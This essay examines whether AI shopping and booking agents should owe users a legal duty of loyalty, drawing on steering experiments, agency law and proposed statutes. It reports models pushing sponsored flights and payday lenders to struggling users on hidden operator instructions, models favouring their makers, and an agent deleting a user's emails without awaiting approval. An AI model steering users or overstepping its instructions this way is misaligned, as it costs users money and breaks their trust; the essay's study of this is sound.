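Suppose a user tells an agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses this example to illustrate an "agentic loyalty problem", and notes that a human agent who did the same would have broken the duty of loyalty. The user sees a purchase within her budget and has no reason to look further.

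Deals like this are a natural next step for companies that already sell advertising around AI answers. Google extended advertisements to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, launched in April 2025, buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) complain that Amazon doesn't tell shoppers how its agents weigh its own products and advertisers against the alternatives. This shows that Amazon has a motive to steer shoppers and doesn't disclose how its agents choose, but not that it steers anyone.

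### Experiments with conflicted assistants

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants on a travel site. The site's instructions, which a real user would not see, mentioned sponsorship deals with three airlines and gently encouraged the model to favor them. A customer wanted to get to Mumbai, and the model had two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. According to a summary by the marketing firm Goodie, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

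Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials each. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. These figures are rough because another model classified the replies. With a different classifier, the 47% became 71% for the same replies. When the customer asked to book the cheaper airline, naming it, GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored one in 79 of 100 trials, usually without clearly saying that it was sponsored.

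The results were worst when the operator instructed the model to promote three payday lenders and the user described being in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. A human financial adviser who obeyed such an instruction would be in serious breach of duty.

A larger commission for the site had little effect on how often the models recommended the expensive flight. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by at most seven percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate from 10–15% to around 90%. The model apparently recommended the expensive flight mainly to customers who could afford it, whereas a trustee may not overcharge a beneficiary because she is rich.

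Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer cut its rate from 45% to 26%. A short request from the customer for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation worked far better, cutting the average to 1% for the downloadable models and to zero for OpenAI's. Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask for such a table is the strongest remedy they measured. But the customer has to know to ask, and in the experiment the model already had both flights. If a site supplied only its sponsors' flights, even an accurate table would leave out the alternatives.

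A sponsor can also influence the conversation before any recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports a small simulation in which an assistant asked a shopper one question about her preferences, which she answered honestly. A separate recommender then chose between two products without knowing which was sponsored. A mild instruction to the assistant changed nothing, but a targeted one raised the sponsored product's share of choices by 30 percentage points over 40 cases and left shoppers with worse matches. An auditor who examined only the recommender would have found no bias. Li warns that this establishes nothing about real consumers or typical assistants.

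Models may also favor their makers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments, including word-association tests in which models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own companies and chief executives. When researchers gave a model a false identity, it favored that identity instead. Matching words is very different from recommending products, but the result suggests that a business could bias an assistant in its own favor just by giving the model its brand name.

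Researchers wrote the instructions in all the sponsorship tests, so the tests show that many models comply with a sponsor, but not whether providers ask them to. The models tested are also older than those on sale in December 2026. According to *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, by the consultancy Forrester, OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, while Anthropic offers its assistant without advertisements. Forrester expects neither position to be permanent, since OpenAI's chief executive had already changed his mind about advertising once. OpenAI's promise has some legal value, because regulators can punish a company that deceives its customers. But OpenAI can withdraw it, and a promise about answers may not cover the questions an assistant asks before answering.

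### Could software owe a duty?

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI agents without claiming that it already binds them. It probably doesn't, because the Restatement, an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

The doctrine does fit the problem of incomplete instructions. In the *Notre Dame Law Review*, Kolt (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which site to use, whom to sell to or what tactics are acceptable. A human agent would have to work out what she would reasonably want, and a duty of loyalty would stop him from using the gaps in her instructions to benefit himself. Kolt argues that users of AI agents need the same protection because they can't write instructions for every contingency.

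The remedies fit much less well. Courts deter disloyal agents by taking their money, but software has none. Engineers could train an AI agent to value its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. AI agents also act too fast for people to watch, and other AI systems used as monitors have the same weaknesses. The trouble is often incompetence rather than disloyalty. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval.

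Remedies are much less of a problem if the company, rather than the AI system, owes the duty, because companies respond to financial penalties and a court can take their profits. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on developers, who train the models, and on deployers, who offer them to users. They doubt that judges would do this without a statute, because an agency relationship requires the user to control whoever acts for her, and ChatGPT users do not control OpenAI.

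Kolt's deeper reservation is that loyalty to one user may be too narrow an aim. An agent that runs an online shop with perfect loyalty to its owner might charge customers unfairly or buy from polluters. He wants agents to serve a wider range of interests. However, fiduciaries already have to obey the law, and a provider free to balance its users' interests against society's would be as hard to hold to account as the directors Tuch's sources worried about.

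Kolt also asks what happens when one company runs both the buyer's agent and the seller's, the difficulty Grimmelmann saw with eBay. The company could at least keep each side's information from the other and earn the same amount whatever price the agents agree on.

### Which assistants, and whose?

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) bases the duty on human-like design. A chatbot that sounds attentive, offers opinions and adapts to the user invites people to treat it as an adviser, so the company that designed it that way should accept an adviser's responsibilities. Under this theory, the design takes the place of the undertaking that English courts look for. A platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asked about small-business loans, and Grok would have to disclose who owns it when a user asked about Elon Musk. Companies could no longer prolong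 conversations at the expense of users' mental health, though an adult could still ask about vaping and get an answer.

The weakness is that a company could escape the duty by making its assistant sound like a machine and still sell its recommendations. A booking agent that says little can still waste a user's money. The Stanford brief avoids this by tying the duty to delegated authority, so it applies only when an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only within that task. But that leaves out a chatbot that a widow consults for months about her savings without asking it to do anything. A statute would need to cover both advice and delegated tasks. An earlier proposal, *AI loyalty*, dealt with assistants such as Alexa and Siri and depends on neither. It calls any AI system loyal to the extent that its designers minimize conflicts of interest, disclose them and put users first.

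Often the user isn't the customer. For example, a travel site pays an AI company for a model and writes the model's instructions, while the traveler pays neither of them for advice. Benthall and Shekman distinguish whom a system serves from who operates it. Their example is a medical system that is loyal to patients, even though a hospital may pay for it, and that has a more obedient interface for the staff who run it.

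That seems right for a hospital but too strict for a shop, whose chatbot is closer to the wine waiter in *Hopcraft*. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard for the Open Markets Institute, offers a workable rule that an agent should work for its user unless the user understands that it works for a company. A shop could therefore use a chatbot that was plainly there to sell, but a company that sold people a personal agent could not also take money from other businesses to influence the agent's choices.

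When the duty is broken, more than one firm may be to blame. In the flight experiment, the travel site's instruction caused the steering, but some models followed it three times as often as others, so training matters too. The site could be held responsible for its instruction, and the developer for selling a model that would send a desperate borrower to a payday lender on request.

### Six steps for designers

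Benthall and Shekman ask what engineers should do once a company owes the duty, leaving aside which companies should owe it. The following example applies their procedure to a travel agent.

1. Establish the context, including its purpose and rules. Booking travel gives the agent no business with the user's diet.
2. Identify the beneficiaries. Here they are the travelers, and the airlines are not among them.
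3. Assess the travelers' interests. Engineers can study what people do, ask what they prefer or survey their well-being. Behavior is a poor guide on its own, because people act against their own interests and because many different aims could explain the same choice. The law can also supply a standard, as it does when it tells trustees to invest prudently.
4. Combine those interests where they compete, for example when 300 travelers want ten seats. Voting theory shows that with three or more options, any rule that picks one winner either has a dictator or rewards people for lying about their preferences. Benthall and Shekman suggest leaving some outcomes unranked and otherwise relying on the duty of impartiality.
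5. Make the system loyal, by training it toward the interests assessed and by adding firm rules such as disclosing conflicts.
6. Take care over foreseeable errors. They imagine a court applying a "prudent user rule" to an addictive social network. Under that rule, treating time spent on the site as proof that users benefit would be negligent.

Assessment is the hardest step, and the most paternalistic. Benthall and Shekman discuss systems that learn what someone values and then plan more patiently than she would. Suppose she can have $100 now or $110 in a year, and she values next year's money at 80% of today's. The $110 is worth $88 to her now, so she takes the $100. An adviser that used 95% would value the $110 at $104.50 and tell her to wait. That may be good advice about a pension, but it depends on someone else's judgment of how patient she ought to be.

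They describe such a procedure as "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for obeying the law. Checking the finished system is easier than judging its design, because the test proposed above for lenders' letters also works on agents, with only the sponsor changed. Li's result means that an auditor has to test whole conversations. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) begins to develop legal tests of agents' loyalty.

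### What a statute might say

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations for companies, beginning in sectors such as health care and finance. Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions. They would not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" users' interests. They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

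Two of these are weaker than they look. A court might not call $25 on a $425 purchase material, although a company could profit greatly from a million such purchases. The exception for informed consent brings back notice and choice, which Richards and Hartzog rejected for data loyalty. Because users will rarely notice a breach or find it worth suing over, the brief calls for regulators to be involved as well. It would also have companies report harmful incidents to the FTC.

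The closest proposal in Congress is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of June 2026, still a discussion draft. It would require providers of agents to register with the FTC and would forbid conduct that benefits the provider "to the detriment of the user". That resembles the first half of the Data Care Act's loyalty test. If the final text leaves out the second half, which requires material harm or a highly offensive use, the buyer who paid $450 would have a good case.

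### Chatbots as products

Other lawmakers would treat a harmful chatbot as a defective product. New Jersey's A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would make chatbot providers responsible for injuries their products cause users, even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that the bill covers businesses that distribute chatbots as well as those that develop them. It would ban the sale of chat logs and restrict their use for advertising, profiling and training. Violations of its specific requirements could cost $5,000 each, and users could sue for their actual losses. The bill cleared one Assembly committee on 19 October and was before another in mid-November. It follows a model bill by EPIC and two other advocacy groups, and is much broader than the California and New York laws on companion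 chatbots.

Strict liability covers harm even when no one profits from it. If a chatbot talks a depressed teenager into hurting himself, his family would not have to show that the company was disloyal or careless. A duty of loyalty would be hard to apply to that case unless the company had encouraged the conversation to keep him online. Strict liability also avoids arguments about whether a shop's chatbot is an adviser or a salesperson, because the seller is liable for a defective product either way.

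Strict product liability does much less about steering. American product liability traditionally covers injuries to people and property, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law. If courts read "injury" in A5607 that way, the traveler who paid double for a flight would have no claim under the strict rule. Even if they read it more broadly, she could recover only what she lost, while a fiduciary would also have to give up the commission. The idea of a product defect also doesn't describe what went wrong, since the assistant worked as the travel site intended.

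A legislature could enact both, but it would have to specify that a compulsory disclaimer doesn't remove the loyalty duty. A5607 would stop providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice, which makes sense as a safety rule. But if the duty depended on the company having taken on an adviser's role, the provider could cite its disclaimer as proof that it never had.
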